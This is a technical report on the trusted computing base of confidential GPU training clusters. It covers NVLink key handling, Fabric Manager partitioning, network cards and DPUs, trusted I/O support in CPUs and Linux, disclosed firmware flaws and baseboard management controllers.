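Even good encryption fails if the switch, or someone who controls it, can get the keys. On the link between the CPU and a GPU, the driver in the VM and a processor on the GPU agree on a secret and derive their keys from it. There is much less public information about the keys GPUs use with each other.

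According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the private keys for the VM's memory and the GPU's memory sit in slots that the hypervisor cannot access. Shutting down the VM or resetting the GPU destroys the keys. The white paper does not say who creates the NVLink keys or whether those keys sit in the same slots. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* could not settle the question by experiment, because the researchers' H100 server did not support confidential mode with several GPUs at the time.

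The simplest arrangement would be for the driver in the VM to create the NVLink keys and send them to each GPU over the encrypted session it already has with that GPU. This would not add anything to the trusted base, because the customer already relies on the driver. However, a compromise of the driver would be worse, because an attacker could decrypt traffic between GPUs as well as traffic between the GPUs and the CPU.

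Alternatively, the GPUs could agree on keys among themselves, so the keys would never have to leave the chips. Each GPU would have to check the other's certificate during the exchange. Otherwise, a malicious switch between GPU 1 and GPU 5 could pose as each to the other and decrypt their traffic. A certificate proves only that NVIDIA made the other GPU, and an attacker can buy a real GPU too, so each GPU would also need a reliable list of the others in its VM.

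Whoever supplies that list is in the trusted base, and so is any software that hands out the keys. If the host's management software did either job, encrypting NVLink would replace the switches in the trusted base with that software.

The GPUs must also never encrypt two messages with the same key and counter value. Nertney and Mandakolathur warn against this reuse in AES-GCM generally. An attacker who records two such messages can learn how their contents differ and may be able to forge new ones. If several GPUs share a key, each needs its own range of counter values.

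A long training run may need new encryption keys before it finishes. According to the August 2025 release notes, neither protected PCIe mode nor single-GPU mode on Blackwell supported replacing keys during a session, which is called key rotation. In protected PCIe mode, customers had to shut down the VM and start it again to get new keys, and a program that used up its counter values would crash. These limits apply to traffic between the CPU and GPU. Training usually sends far more data over NVLink, so the same limits there could interrupt a run that lasts for weeks. The notes don't cover keys for encrypted NVLink on Blackwell, which NVIDIA didn't yet support.

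All eight GPUs hold the gradients in plaintext, whichever arrangement NVIDIA uses. The customer has to attest each one before it receives any secrets, because a single bad GPU could read the messages that the encryption hides from the switches.

### Switches that add up gradients

GPUs normally exchange gradients and add them up themselves, but newer NVSwitches can add them in transit and send each GPU the total, which reduces traffic. A switch cannot do this with AES ciphertext, because adding two encrypted numbers does not produce the encrypted sum. It needs either plaintext or the decryption keys, and either one puts it back in the trusted base. NVIDIA's current software seems to avoid the problem by turning the feature off. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode on Blackwell blocks NVSwitch multicast, in which a switch copies one message to many GPUs, and CUDA programs use the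 same interface for in-switch addition. The August 2025 release notes list that interface as unsupported in Hopper's protected PCIe mode too, even though the switches there already handle plaintext. A customer who wants in-switch addition in a future system should ask whether the switch decrypts anything.

### The Vera Rubin rack

NVIDIA had already joined 72 GPUs over NVLink in Blackwell racks such as the GB300 NVL72, but it says the Vera Rubin NVL72 is the first system in which its confidential computing covers a whole rack. WWT's *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform*, a business partner's reprint of an NVIDIA article, calls this system the "first rack-scale trusted execution environment". A trusted execution environment is a protected area for running software, such as a confidential VM. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* reported that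 NVIDIA credited confidential computing features in its new Vera CPU at the launch briefing. NVIDIA's platform page now says the system is ramping into full production.

Descriptions of what the rack protects vary in breadth. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a single security domain that contains the GPUs, the CPUs and "interconnects". The platform page extends the protection to "the full rack-scale platform", a phrase that could include network cards. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* more specifically lists the CPUs, the GPUs and the whole NVLink domain. StorageReview and VentureBeat both reported that the rack encrypts data on every bus, but they were covering an announcement and had not tested the rack.

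If the GPUs encrypt everything they send over NVLink, the switches can stay outside the trusted base, under the same conditions as in a Blackwell server. But a security domain that includes interconnects could also mean that the customer has to trust the switches. NVIDIA doesn't specify which meaning it intends on either page. The pages also omit the cipher, the source of the keys, and whether the switches can still add up gradients in confidential mode.

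The answer matters more in a rack because its NVLink switches run their own operating system, NVOS. If the switches handled plaintext, both NVOS and the switch chips would join the trusted base. NVIDIA's *Attestation* (2026), part of the NVOS manual, lists two ways to check the operating system, one based on SPDM and the other on a TPM. An operator might want such checks even for switches that carry only ciphertext, because a compromised switch can still stop a run.

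According to VentureBeat, AMD has given priority to open standards in its competing rack, Helios, including Ultra Accelerator Link for connections between accelerators. An open standard lets outsiders examine how the devices are supposed to exchange keys, even if the firmware that does it is closed. In its forum reply, NVIDIA counted NVLink's secrecy as an obstacle to attackers, but that secrecy also makes the design harder for customers to check. VentureBeat does not say whether Helios encrypts traffic between its GPUs, so its comparison doesn't show which rack has the smaller trusted computing base.

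The trusted base of a Vera Rubin rack also depends on how the customer chooses to run it, not only on the hardware. NVIDIA offers confidential VMs, confidential containers and, most recently, dedicated "bare-metal" machines, on which the customer runs the host software, according to its documentation. NVIDIA launched the bare-metal option on 21 October 2026, according to *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet 界面新闻. This option keeps the infrastructure owner outside the trust boundary but puts the customer's own host software and administrators inside it, whereas a confidential VM excludes the host software.

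Not every option is ready for a whole rack. For confidential containers, NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* lists eight-GPU setups for the H100, H200 and B200, but no rack-scale system.

Keys are also harder to manage across a rack. In an eight-GPU server, one driver in one VM has an encrypted session with every GPU and could give them all their NVLink keys. The CPUs in an NVL72 rack sit in separate trays, each with its own operating system, so no single driver has a session with every GPU. Before a GPU in one tray shares a key with a GPU in another, something has to establish that both trays are assigned to the same customer. If the operator's software does this, the customer has to trust that software, even if the switches carry gradients only in encrypted form.

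## Fabric managers, the software that sets routes and partitions

An NVSwitch forwards packets according to tables that software writes into it. The main program that writes these tables is NVIDIA's Fabric Manager, which also decides which GPUs may exchange data over NVLink. A customer who rents a whole eight-GPU server can run Fabric Manager inside the confidential VM. In a rack, it runs on one of the switches, normally under the operator's control.

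### Routes and partitions

NVIDIA (2019) has revised its Fabric Manager guide through four generations of NVSwitch. Fabric Manager had to start the NVLink connections on A100 and earlier servers, but on newer servers the links start by themselves. On Hopper, Fabric Manager still writes the switches' routing tables and sets up the routes inside each GPU.

Blackwell servers use two programs to set routes and partitions. The NVLink Subnet Manager, which NVIDIA adapted from its InfiniBand switches, writes the switch tables. Fabric Manager configures the links and the GPUs' own routes, and accepts requests to create or remove partitions. The two programs' settings have to match, so a customer who relies on one program also relies on the other.

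A partition is a group of GPUs that may communicate over NVLink. For an eight-GPU server, NVIDIA's default list has one partition of eight GPUs, two of four, four of two and eight of one. Fabric Manager won't activate a partition that shares a GPU with one already active. An operator can replace the default list with a custom file.

The hardware detects some configuration mistakes. If a packet breaks a switch's access rules, the switch reports an error, the traffic stalls and the GPU driver aborts the job. NVIDIA says that only an incorrect partition configuration can cause this error. But the switch checks packets only against its own rules, so it reports no error if Fabric Manager has put the wrong GPU in a partition and set every table to match.

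Such a mix-up could easily happen by accident. *Virtualizing NVIDIA HGX B200 GPUs with Open Source* (Yucesoy and Satzger, 2025), by two engineers at the cloud company Ubicloud, warns that Fabric Manager's GPU numbers do not follow the order of the GPUs' PCI addresses, so the operator's software has to translate between them. If it mismatches a GPU, a tenant could receive one whose links lead into another tenant's partition.

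NVIDIA supplies a tool, nvswitch-audit, that reads the tables back from the switches and counts the links between each pair of GPUs. The guide recommends running it whenever a partition starts or stops. The tool does not work on the newer B200 and B300 servers.

### Who controls the software

NVIDIA's guide says that the switches in a shared server "must be controlled by the trusted software". Whether the customer or the operator controls that software depends on where it runs.

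In full passthrough, the host gives a VM the GPUs and switches, and Fabric Manager runs inside that VM. On H100 and B200 servers, the VM must take either all eight GPUs or a single GPU with its NVLinks turned off. The eight-GPU option fits NVIDIA's confidential modes for whole servers. The customer can measure Fabric Manager along with the rest of the VM's software, and the operator's administrators can't log in to change its settings. The host may still be able to interfere with Fabric Manager's commands on their way to the switches, since the guide does not mention encrypting them. Even then, a wrong route could not reach another tenant's GPU, because the server has no other tenant.

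To divide a server among tenants, an operator can run Fabric Manager in a service VM, a small privileged VM that permanently controls the switches. NVIDIA gives its own service VMs two virtual processors and 4 GB of memory. Tenants receive only GPUs and cannot see the switches.

The host's hypervisor still chooses a partition, calls Fabric Manager to activate it and passes the GPUs to the tenant's VM. If Fabric Manager restarts, it waits up to 60 seconds for the hypervisor to list the active partitions, then enables routes for those partitions only. A malicious hypervisor could supply a false list.

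Tenants can also reach the service VM. On H100 and later servers, GPUs in a tenant's VM send special packets over NVLink to Fabric Manager to get their settings and to request changes for in-switch addition. A flaw in how Fabric Manager reads those packets might let one tenant interfere with the others.

Ubicloud runs Fabric Manager directly on the host. Its management system finds a free partition of the right size, activates it, starts the VM with the matching GPUs, and releases the partition when the VM stops. Kubernetes' *Fabric Manager partitioning* describes a driver that makes similar requests on each server. The driver rejects any request for GPUs that cross partition boundaries.

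Yucesoy and Satzger found that the driver in a tenant's VM must match the host's Fabric Manager version exactly, although NVIDIA's guide says the two can have different versions. If the versions must match, a tenant who needs a security fix in the driver may have to wait for the operator to update the host.

### Control of a rack

In a GB200 rack, Fabric Manager, the Subnet Manager and NMX-Controller, which receives administrators' requests, run on a switch tray. NVIDIA's partition guide (2025) calls these three programs the control plane. They run under NVOS, which NVIDIA describes as a Linux-based operating system. An administrator can log in to the lead switch and type commands, or make the same changes through a programming interface. NVIDIA's *NVLink Partitioning* describes a separate controller that lets operators manage partitions without knowing how the rack is wired.

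By default, the rack starts with one partition that contains every GPU. To separate tenants, the administrator has to delete or shrink that partition and create others. Fabric Manager normally restores the administrator's partitions after a restart. But if the settings to erase its saved state and to create the default partition are both on, a restart deletes the tenants' partitions and puts all the GPUs back into one.

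The administrator can define a partition by the GPUs' permanent identifiers or by their positions in the rack. If a technician replaces a tray in a partition defined by position, the new tray's GPUs join that partition automatically. If the partition is defined by identifiers, the new GPUs stay out until the administrator adds them, which makes identifiers safer against someone who can swap hardware.

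### Sharing memory between machines

A partition allows GPUs to communicate, but programs on different machines must also arrange which parts of GPU memory to share. In an NVLink rack, a service called IMEX (Internode Memory Exchange) coordinates this. One machine offers a region of memory and another imports it. The data travels over NVLink, but according to NVIDIA, the IMEX services exchange their own messages over the machines' ordinary network.

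IMEX runs only on the machines that hold GPUs. NVIDIA's *Getting Started with IMEX* tells operators who use VMs to install IMEX inside the VMs, so the VM's owner has to trust it. Kubernetes' *ComputeDomains* describes a driver that starts a set of IMEX services for each job by default, but an operator can run IMEX on the host instead and would then control it.

On AWS, the customer configures IMEX with the network address of every machine in the job, as AWS's *Configure UltraServer instances* explains. A wrong address could let in a machine from outside the job. The IMEX services also need to authenticate one another, or an attacker on the ordinary network might pose as one of the job's machines.

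Some operators use IMEX instead of partitions. NVIDIA's *NVLink Partition Management* says that the scheduler and IMEX often provide enough isolation by themselves. That may be true for teams in one company, but IMEX is a weaker defense against a hostile tenant, who may have full control of a machine and could tamper with the copy of IMEX running on it. Partitions would be harder for the tenant to change because the control plane sets them from the switch tray.

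### Plaintext and encrypted links

Suppose two tenants share a rack and their GPUs exchange plaintext. A malicious Fabric Manager could add one of tenant B's GPUs to tenant A's partition, and that GPU could then receive A's gradients or try to write to A's memory. A malicious Subnet Manager could misdirect packets by changing the switch tables. Both programs are therefore in the trusted base for confidentiality and integrity, along with NVOS and every administrator who can log in to the lead switch.

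If the links used authenticated encryption, the same faults could only stall A's job or reveal its traffic patterns. Fabric Manager would then be outside A's trusted base, but only if it neither handles the keys nor decides who receives them.

NVIDIA's documentation does not settle whether it does either. The Fabric Manager guide and the GB200 partition guide do not mention link encryption. The partition guide says that GPUs can communicate only if they have the same "Pkey", or partition key, which is a label that marks membership of a partition and is not used for encryption.

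Fabric Manager could be in the trusted base even if it never handles an encryption key, because GPUs get their partition membership from it. If GPUs shared keys with every member of their partition, a malicious Fabric Manager could expose the keys to an attacker's GPU by adding that GPU to the partition.

Encryption helps less when Fabric Manager runs inside the customer's VM. The software has full administrative rights by default, so a malicious copy could read the training program's memory without using NVLink. NVIDIA explains how to run Fabric Manager from an ordinary account, which would limit the damage.

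| Where Fabric Manager runs | Who controls it | Plaintext links | Encrypted links, if it has no influence over keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's VM, with all eight GPUs | Customer | Trusted | Trusted, because it runs with full rights in the VM |
| Service VM | Operator | Trusted | Outside the trusted base |
| Host | Operator | Trusted | Outside the trusted base |
| Switch tray in a rack | Usually the operator | Trusted | Outside the trusted base |

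NVIDIA's confidential modes for eight-GPU servers use the arrangement in the first row. A rack shared by several tenants depends on the arrangement in the last row, so the missing information about keys matters most for that row.

### Moving a GPU from one tenant to another

Suppose tenant A has finished a training run on a GB200 rack and the operator wants to give one of A's GPUs to tenant B. After A's VM shuts down, the GPU may still hold weights in memory, A's settings in registers, and routes to the other GPUs in A's partition.

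A GPU can belong to only one partition at a time, so the administrator first removes the GPU from A's partition. According to NVIDIA's partition guide, the GPU's NVLinks stay active after removal, and it still reports a successful connection to the fabric even though that status is out of date.

The administrator then adds the GPU to B's partition and resets the GPU, which clears its memory, registers and old routes. Fabric Manager rediscovers the GPU and gives it the routes for B's partition.

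NVIDIA's instructions for dividing a 72-GPU rack into two partitions show why the reset matters. After the administrator changed the partitions on the switch, some GPUs still reported the number of the deleted default partition, and others reported numbers that matched no partition. Both groups showed the right number only after a reset.

The partition guide recommends this reset, particularly when a GPU changes tenants, but does not describe Fabric Manager enforcing it. If the operator forgets the reset, B might find A's weights in the GPU's memory, or the GPU might keep routes into A's partition. The switch tables should block packets on those routes, but they don't protect data left in memory.

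Hopper servers that use a service VM need a similar sequence. The hypervisor shuts down A's VM, asks Fabric Manager to deactivate the partition, and resets the GPUs unless the shutdown already reset them. It then activates a partition for B and starts B's VM. On A100 servers, the hypervisor must attach the GPUs to the service VM and then pass them to B without resetting them in between, because a reset would leave their NVLinks inactive. B therefore receives GPUs that the operator's software has just handled. NVIDIA removed the attachment step for Hopper.

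A confidential GPU protects A better, because its firewall blocks the host from A's data and its firmware erases the memory after a reset. A then relies more on NVIDIA's firmware than on the operator's diligence. B can check which partition the GPU is in with NVIDIA's standard command-line tool, but the number it shows comes from Fabric Manager, so it is weak evidence if B doesn't trust Fabric Manager.

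In a GB200 rack, VMs can still be exposed to each other through CPU memory, even after correct partitioning and a reset. Each CPU connects directly to two GPUs, and Extended GPU Memory lets both use part of the CPU's memory. This access bypasses a layer of address translation that normally keeps VMs apart. NVIDIA warns that the feature breaks isolation if the two GPUs belong to different VMs or partitions, and advises operators to turn it off unless a partition consists of whole trays. Encrypting NVLink would not help, because this traffic travels over the direct connection between the GPU and the CPU.

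## Network cards and data processing units

Gradients sent to machines outside the server or rack pass through network cards. A customer can keep a card out of the trusted computing base by encrypting all data before it reaches the card. This slows large training runs, which normally rely on the card reading gradients directly from GPU memory for speed.

### Why an ordinary network card can stay outside

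A network card reads and writes a computer's memory without going through the CPU's cores, a technique called direct memory access (DMA). Like a GPU, it collects a confidential VM's data from a bounce buffer. As *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* explains, software in the VM encrypts network traffic before it enters the buffer, usually with TLS, the protocol behind secure websites. LUKS, Linux's disk encryption, encrypts data sent to storage.

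A customer can keep a network card out of the trusted base because the card only delivers data and doesn't need to decrypt it. A GPU has to compute on plaintext, so the customer can't exclude it in the same way.

When two confidential VMs have checked each other's attestation and communicate over TLS, a malicious network card can block or delay their data but can't read it or change it undetected. It can still send malformed data to a VM's network driver, as a malicious host can.

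### Direct access to GPU memory

When both servers use bounce buffers, sending a gradient message from a GPU in server A to a GPU in server B takes six rounds of encryption or decryption, four of them on CPUs. GPU A encrypts the gradients for its VM, which decrypts them, encrypts them again for the network and passes them to the network card. In server B, the VM decrypts the network traffic and encrypts the gradients for GPU B, which decrypts them. The CPUs in an eight-GPU Rubin server would have to keep up with eight network connections at once.

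Ordinary training clusters use remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets a network card write data into another machine's memory without that machine's CPU copying it. NVIDIA's GPUDirect RDMA extends this to GPU memory, so gradients can travel from a GPU in one machine, through both machines' network cards, to a GPU in the other.

A confidential GPU's firewall keeps other devices out of the protected region that holds the gradients, so the network card cannot read them directly. Either the GPU must encrypt the gradients and place the ciphertext in memory that the card can read, or the customer must admit the card to the trusted computing base and let it handle plaintext.

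*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* outlines how two GPUs in the same server exchange encrypted data. The sending GPU writes ciphertext to a small buffer in GPU memory outside the protected region. The receiving GPU copies the ciphertext and decrypts it into its own protected region. A network card could read ciphertext from the same kind of buffer.

### How a confidential VM accepts a device

Trusted I/O uses three standards to let a confidential VM admit a device. SPDM identifies the device, IDE (Integrity and Data Encryption) protects its PCIe traffic, and TDISP (the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol) controls how the device joins the VM. Intel's version is called TDX Connect, and AMD's is called SEV-TIO.

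Both versions need a trusted manager on the CPU's side to handle keys. On Intel servers this is the TDX module, and on AMD servers it is firmware on the security processor. A matching component on the device answers the manager's requests. Intel's *TDX Connect Architecture Specification* (2025) sets out the process, which for a network card would run as follows:

1. The host asks the TDX module to open an SPDM session with the card. The card supplies its certificates and signed measurements. The host relays the messages, but once the two ends have agreed on keys it cannot read or alter them undetected.
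2. The TDX module uses the session to install IDE keys in the CPU and the card. From then on, the two ends encrypt and authenticate the PCIe traffic they exchange for the VM.
3. The host configures the part of the card that it will assign to the VM, called a device interface, and asks the TDX module to lock it. If anyone changes the locked settings, the interface enters an error state, in which it must not expose the VM's data.
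4. The host gives the VM the card's certificates, measurements and a report of the locked settings. The VM hashes these records, and the TDX module compares the hashes with its own copies to catch tampering by the host. The VM then decides whether the card's identity, firmware and settings are acceptable.
5. If the VM accepts the card, the TDX module activates the card's access to private memory, and the interface starts running.

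Intel chose a form of IDE that encrypts data all the way from the CPU to the device, which keeps any PCIe switches between them out of the trusted base. Nertney and Mandakolathur add that the switches must still support passing IDE traffic through.

The host's own software could install link keys more simply, but a confidential VM would then have no basis for trusting them. *PCIe Link Encryption and Device Authentication* (Williams, 2025) explains that the VM must later be able to query the trusted manager about whether it can certify the device. The host's Linux kernel cannot give that assurance because it is outside the VM's trusted computing base.

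The measurements in step 4 may be old, because the host can save them when it first connects the card and give the same copy to every VM. To get fresh evidence, a VM can supply a random number for the card to sign along with new measurements. A customer might ask for this after a security update, to check that the card is running the fixed firmware.

The host can take the card away from a VM at any time. A VM that gives up a card must confirm the disconnection with the TDX module before it reuses the memory the card could access. If it relies on the host's report instead, the card may still have access to that memory.

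### What the VM gives an accepted card

In TDX Connect, accepting a device means adding it to the VM's trusted computing base. The customer then relies on the card's chips and firmware, and on the maker's signing keys. Encryption on the PCIe link does not reduce this reliance, because the card holds the encryption keys for its end.

After the VM accepts the card, the TDX module connects the card's address tables to the same protected page tables that the VM uses. A malicious card could then apparently read or change anything in the VM's private memory, including the training program, encryption keys and any weights held there. If the VM instead encrypts data before putting it in a shared buffer, the card receives only ciphertext. Accepting the card saves some encryption work but requires much more trust in a device that only needs to deliver data.

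Several tenants can share one card, which can present many virtual functions that each look like a separate card to a different VM. All the interfaces on a device share one SPDM session and one default IDE stream, so link encryption does not separate the tenants. Once their data is inside the card, they depend on its hardware and firmware for isolation.

Even after the VM accepts the network card, two parts of the route remain unprotected. IDE ends at the card, so the gradients must still be encrypted before they go out over the network. The path between the GPU and the card is also unprotected, because GPUDirect RDMA uses that path while TDX Connect protects traffic between the CPU and the card. The GPU and card would need their own encrypted link, and the GPU would need a trustworthy way to identify the card the VM had accepted.

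### Support in CPUs, Linux and NVIDIA's drivers

AnandP (2025), in *Announcing Intel TDX Connect Support on Intel Xeon 6*, announced that many Xeon 6 processors supported TDX Connect and expected operating systems and devices to be ready later that year. Microsoft was in the early stages of developing Azure support, and NVIDIA planned support on Blackwell.

Software support has taken longer. Linux gained PCIe link encryption and device authentication in version 6.19, and Kernel Newbies' *Linux 6.19 was released on Sunday, 8 February 2026* (2026) lists them among the release's main features. That version included only AMD's implementation and did not let a confidential VM accept a device. Williams notes that link encryption may still be useful by itself because it can stop an attacker who inserts hardware on the PCIe link from capturing plaintext.

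Kardashevskiy (2026), in *PCI/TSM*, lists four phases for the Linux work. The first encrypts the link, the second lets a host lock a device and a VM accept it, the third adds private memory access, and the fourth delivers the device's certificates and measurements. In February 2026 he submitted patches for the second phase on AMD. A month later, Xu (2026) submitted patches for the first phase on Intel, aiming for Linux 7.1, a schedule he called "quite aggressive".

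Progress in the main Linux kernel then appears to have stalled for a time. A change log for the central file, *kernel/linux.git/drivers/pci/tsm.c, branch v7.2-rc5* (2025), shows no changes after November 2025, when the VM's side of the process consisted of placeholders. A vendor could ship the missing parts in its own version of Linux, but the customer would depend on code that the kernel's maintainers had not yet merged.

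Intel was still changing its interface in September 2026, when it published a new specification for a "simplified" TDX Connect architecture. According to the release notes for version 590 of NVIDIA's driver, which *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* cites, both Hopper and Blackwell support only encrypted transfers through bounce buffers. A user got encrypted NVLink working on eight B200s with the same driver version, so encryption between GPUs reached customers before trusted I/O did.

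### Three places to encrypt traffic between servers

Since accepting a card doesn't protect the cable beyond it, the customer has to choose where to encrypt gradients for the network.

| | Software in the VM | The GPU | The network card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the keys | The VM | The GPU, and any software that sets its keys | The card, and whoever configures it |
| What the card handles | Ciphertext | Ciphertext | Plaintext |
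| Firmware added to the trusted base | None | None | The card's, and possibly a DPU's |
| Direct card access to GPU memory | No | Yes, to ciphertext | Yes, to plaintext |
| Main cost | CPU time and extra copying | GPU work and a new system for sharing keys | More firmware and possibly the operator to trust |

Encryption in the VM needs no new hardware and no trust in the card, but the data has to take the slow route through the CPUs. It suits training data and checkpoints, which already go through the CPU, better than it suits gradients.

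Encrypting on the GPU would give the best mix of speed and trust, because the customer already trusts the GPU's firmware and the network card could move ciphertext without help from the CPU. The difficulty is sharing keys among GPUs that belong to different VMs. The VMs could check each other's attestation, agree on keys over TLS, and pass the keys to their GPUs over the encrypted sessions they already have. As with NVLink, each GPU would also need to check authentication tags and message counters.

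Encrypting on the network card is probably the fastest option. In CRN Asia's *Nvidia reveals BlueField-4 DPU, packed with 64-Core Grace CPU*, an NVIDIA representative said that ConnectX-9 cards have encryption hardware and provide security "at line speed". But the gradients reach the card as plaintext, so the trusted computing base must include the card, and also the PCIe link unless IDE protects it.

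If the operator sets the card's encryption keys, encryption protects the gradients from someone tapping the cable but not from the operator. An operator could truthfully advertise an encrypted network no matter who sets the keys, so a customer should ask who sets them as well as whether the traffic is encrypted.

### Data processing units

BlueField-4, NVIDIA's current data processing unit (DPU), combines a 64-core Grace CPU with ConnectX-9 networking. Canonical offers Ubuntu for the device and suggests running intrusion detection and encryption on the DPU. Cloud operators use DPUs to separate their software from the tenant's.

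That software runs on DOCA, NVIDIA's platform for its DPUs. NVIDIA's *Redefining Secure AI Infrastructure with NVIDIA BlueField Astra* describes five DOCA services:

| Service | What it does |
|---|---|
| Host-Based Networking | Separates tenants on the network that connects users and applications to the cluster |
| Open vSwitch | Controls which GPU servers can reach one another |
| SNAP | Handles storage traffic for the host |
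| Argus | Monitors activity for signs of attack |
| DMS | Finds, configures and updates devices |

A more recent design, called Astra (Advanced Secure Trusted Resource Architecture), also gives the DPU control over the other network cards. The DPU connects directly to each ConnectX-9 card in the server, configures the cards without using the host's CPU, and receives the operator's instructions through a separate management port. NVIDIA says this is the first time a DPU has controlled all network traffic into and out of a server. According to an NVIDIA data sheet, Astra is available only in select Rubin systems.

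Tenants can send data through the ConnectX-9 cards but cannot view or change how the operator has configured them. This restriction makes sense for the operator, particularly when a tenant rents a bare-metal machine and controls its operating system. Such a tenant could tamper with network rules on the host but cannot access rules on the DPU.

NVIDIA calls the DPU a "trusted control point", but the trust here is the operator's. A tenant who uses confidential computing has reason to distrust the DPU, yet Astra gives it control of every network route out of the server, and some of the tenant's data may also pass through it.

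The tenant can accept this if all the data is already encrypted. But if the tenant relies on the network cards for encryption, Astra becomes part of the trusted base. Tenants have no access to the cards' management functions, so the operator's DPU would presumably set the encryption keys.

Which traffic passes through the DPU also depends on the type of network. According to WWT, a reseller of NVIDIA's products, BlueField-4 handles a server's ordinary Ethernet and storage traffic, while InfiniBand traffic between GPUs goes through separate ConnectX-9 cards. In an InfiniBand cluster, training data and checkpoints would therefore pass through the DPU, while gradients would bypass it but still pass through the firmware of the ConnectX-9 cards.

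For storage, WWT says the DPU appears to the host as a local disk. Encrypting the disk inside the VM keeps the contents secret, but it may not stop a malicious DPU from returning an old copy of a file, because ordinary disk encryption doesn't usually detect outdated data. A run that restarted after a crash could then resume from an old checkpoint. To prevent this, the training program could authenticate each checkpoint and record the latest checkpoint's number somewhere the DPU cannot change.

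WWT describes Argus as analyzing parts of the host kernel's memory in real time. This should be harmless to a tenant in a confidential VM, because the CPU keeps devices out of the VM's private memory. On a bare-metal machine, however, the host kernel belongs to the tenant, so monitoring that protects the operator could expose some of the tenant's system unless the machine's confidential mode blocks the DPU from reading that memory.

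### Flaws in network firmware

NVIDIA has disclosed several serious flaws in ConnectX and BlueField products since 2024. The UAE Cyber Security Council (2025) and Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE (*CVE-2025-23350*, 2026, and related entries), published advisories on most of the flaws below. Cyber Security News' *NVIDIA BlueField Vulnerability Enables Code Execution Attacks* reported the latest. The scores use CVSS, a standard severity scale that runs to 10.

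| Disclosed | Flaw | Affected part | Severity | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | CVE-2024-0105 | ConnectX firmware | 8.9 | Outage, altered data, limited leaks |
| September 2025 | CVE-2025-23256 | BlueField | High | Altered data |
| 22 October 2025 | CVE-2025-23299 | Management interface of both products | 6.7, medium | Attacker with high privileges runs code |
| 1 July 2026 | CVE-2025-23350 | Command interface of both products | Critical | Attacker runs code on the device |
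| 1 July 2026 | CVE-2025-23351 | Command interface of both products | 9.0, critical | User of a virtual function runs code on the device |
| July 2026 | CVE-2026-65094 | BlueField-3's Virtio-Net software | 9.0 | VM user with low privileges runs code |

CVE-2025-23351 matters especially for shared cards, where operators give virtual functions to tenants. One tenant could have sent crafted input to the card and taken control of it while other tenants were using it. Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-23351* (2026) lists affected products from several generations, going back to ConnectX-4.

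Such an attack would have done little harm to a tenant whose VM encrypted its traffic, apart from disrupting service. It could have done much more harm to a tenant who had accepted the card through trusted I/O, because the attacker would control a device with access to the VM's private memory. Link encryption would not have helped, since the attacker's code would run on the card, where the data is in plaintext.

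CVE-2026-65094 affects the software that BlueField-3 uses to imitate a standard virtual network card. Cyber Security News reported that an attacker in a VM could write chosen data to memory locations on the device, and that the damage could spread beyond the flawed component. NVIDIA found this flaw itself and knew of no attacks when it disclosed it. It released fixes on 28 July 2026, according to AhnLab's *Security Update Advisory for NVIDIA (Networking Bluefield ConnectX) Products* (2026). According to heise online's *Nvidia security vulnerabilities*, there had been no reports of attacks using the September 2025 flaws either.

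Fixes can take months to reach servers. Dell's *DSA-2026-121* (2026) first announced updates for CVE-2025-23299 on 3 March 2026, more than four months after the flaw became public. Dell sends customers to NVIDIA for the BlueField-2 and BlueField-3 updates. A tenant usually cannot install these updates because the operator controls the cards.

### What the devices can attest

Attestation can at least show a tenant whether the operator has installed an update. Converge Digest reports that BlueField-4 has a hardware root of trust, checks its firmware at start-up and supports attestation with SPDM 1.1. TDX Connect uses SPDM 1.2, so a BlueField-4 limited to 1.1 would not meet Intel's requirements for trusted I/O, though a verifier could still check its firmware.

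The form of the evidence affects how much of the card a verifier has to trust. In some devices, a root of trust takes the measurements while less protected firmware handles the SPDM session. If the verifier relied only on the session's encryption, that firmware could forge the measurements. Intel therefore passes the VM a record signed with the device's private key. The firmware cannot forge this record unless it has access to the key.

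A verifier also needs current reference values for every kind of card in the cluster. NVIDIA's list of long-term releases has separate version numbers for BlueField-3, its board controller and each ConnectX model. Even current reference values would not reveal an attacker who took over a card after start-up, because the start-up measurements would stay the same.

DPUs are harder to check than simple cards because so much of their software comes from the operator. NVIDIA can publish hashes for its own firmware, but the operator chooses the operating system, the services and the network rules. A report that covers only the firmware would leave those unchecked. The tenant would also need measurements of the operator's software and a reason to trust that software, such as published source code that an outside auditor had reviewed.

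## Baseboard management controllers and other board firmware

Every server in a training cluster has a baseboard management controller (BMC), which lets the operator restart the machine, load a different operating system or replace firmware. Confidential computing treats the BMC as hostile, and an attacker who takes control of one can't simply read a confidential VM's memory. But the BMC has some control over the parts that power the chips, describe the memory and start the CPU. Researchers broke AMD's confidential VMs by tampering with memory-module data in 2024 and with start-up firmware in work published in 2026.

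### What a BMC can do

A BMC has its own processor, memory and flash storage, and usually its own copy of Linux. *Lights Out* (Moore, 2026) explains that the BMC runs on standby power, so it starts before the main CPU and keeps running after the CPU shuts down. Technicians connect to it through a dedicated network port or one it shares with the server. The operator may have written a shared port's firewall rules without considering the BMC.

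One BMC login gives a technician the server's screen, keyboard and power switch, and lets them start the server from a virtual disk. The BMC also records temperature, power draw and fan speed, and NVIDIA notes that the BMC can do some of its work without powering on the host. On Dell servers, the BMC provides disk volumes containing code that the main CPU runs before any operating system loads. HPE's iLO 4 controller has a 16 MB window into the host's memory, and in 2019 researchers used that window to recover encryption keys from a machine that the NotPetya malware had locked.

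A confidential VM should withstand all of this. Someone who starts their own operating system through the BMC becomes a malicious host, which the VM is already designed to resist. The restart also destroys the VM's memory keys. A memory window like HPE's would show only encrypted data.

Customers have good reason to want the BMC outside the trusted computing base. *Broken Trust* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2026) counts 8.9 million lines of C in a BMC's bootloader, kernel and libraries, compared with 6.5 million in a standard build of the Linux kernel.

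### Other parts with firmware or stored settings

An eight-GPU server has a second management controller on the board that holds the GPUs. It collects readings from the GPUs and NVSwitches, passes firmware updates to them and reports to the main BMC. The server also contains several smaller parts that a customer rarely hears about:

| Part | Job |
|---|---|
| External root of trust | Checks a device's stored firmware before the device starts |
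| Programmable logic | Controls the order in which chips receive power and leave reset |
| PCIe switch | Connects several devices to one CPU port |
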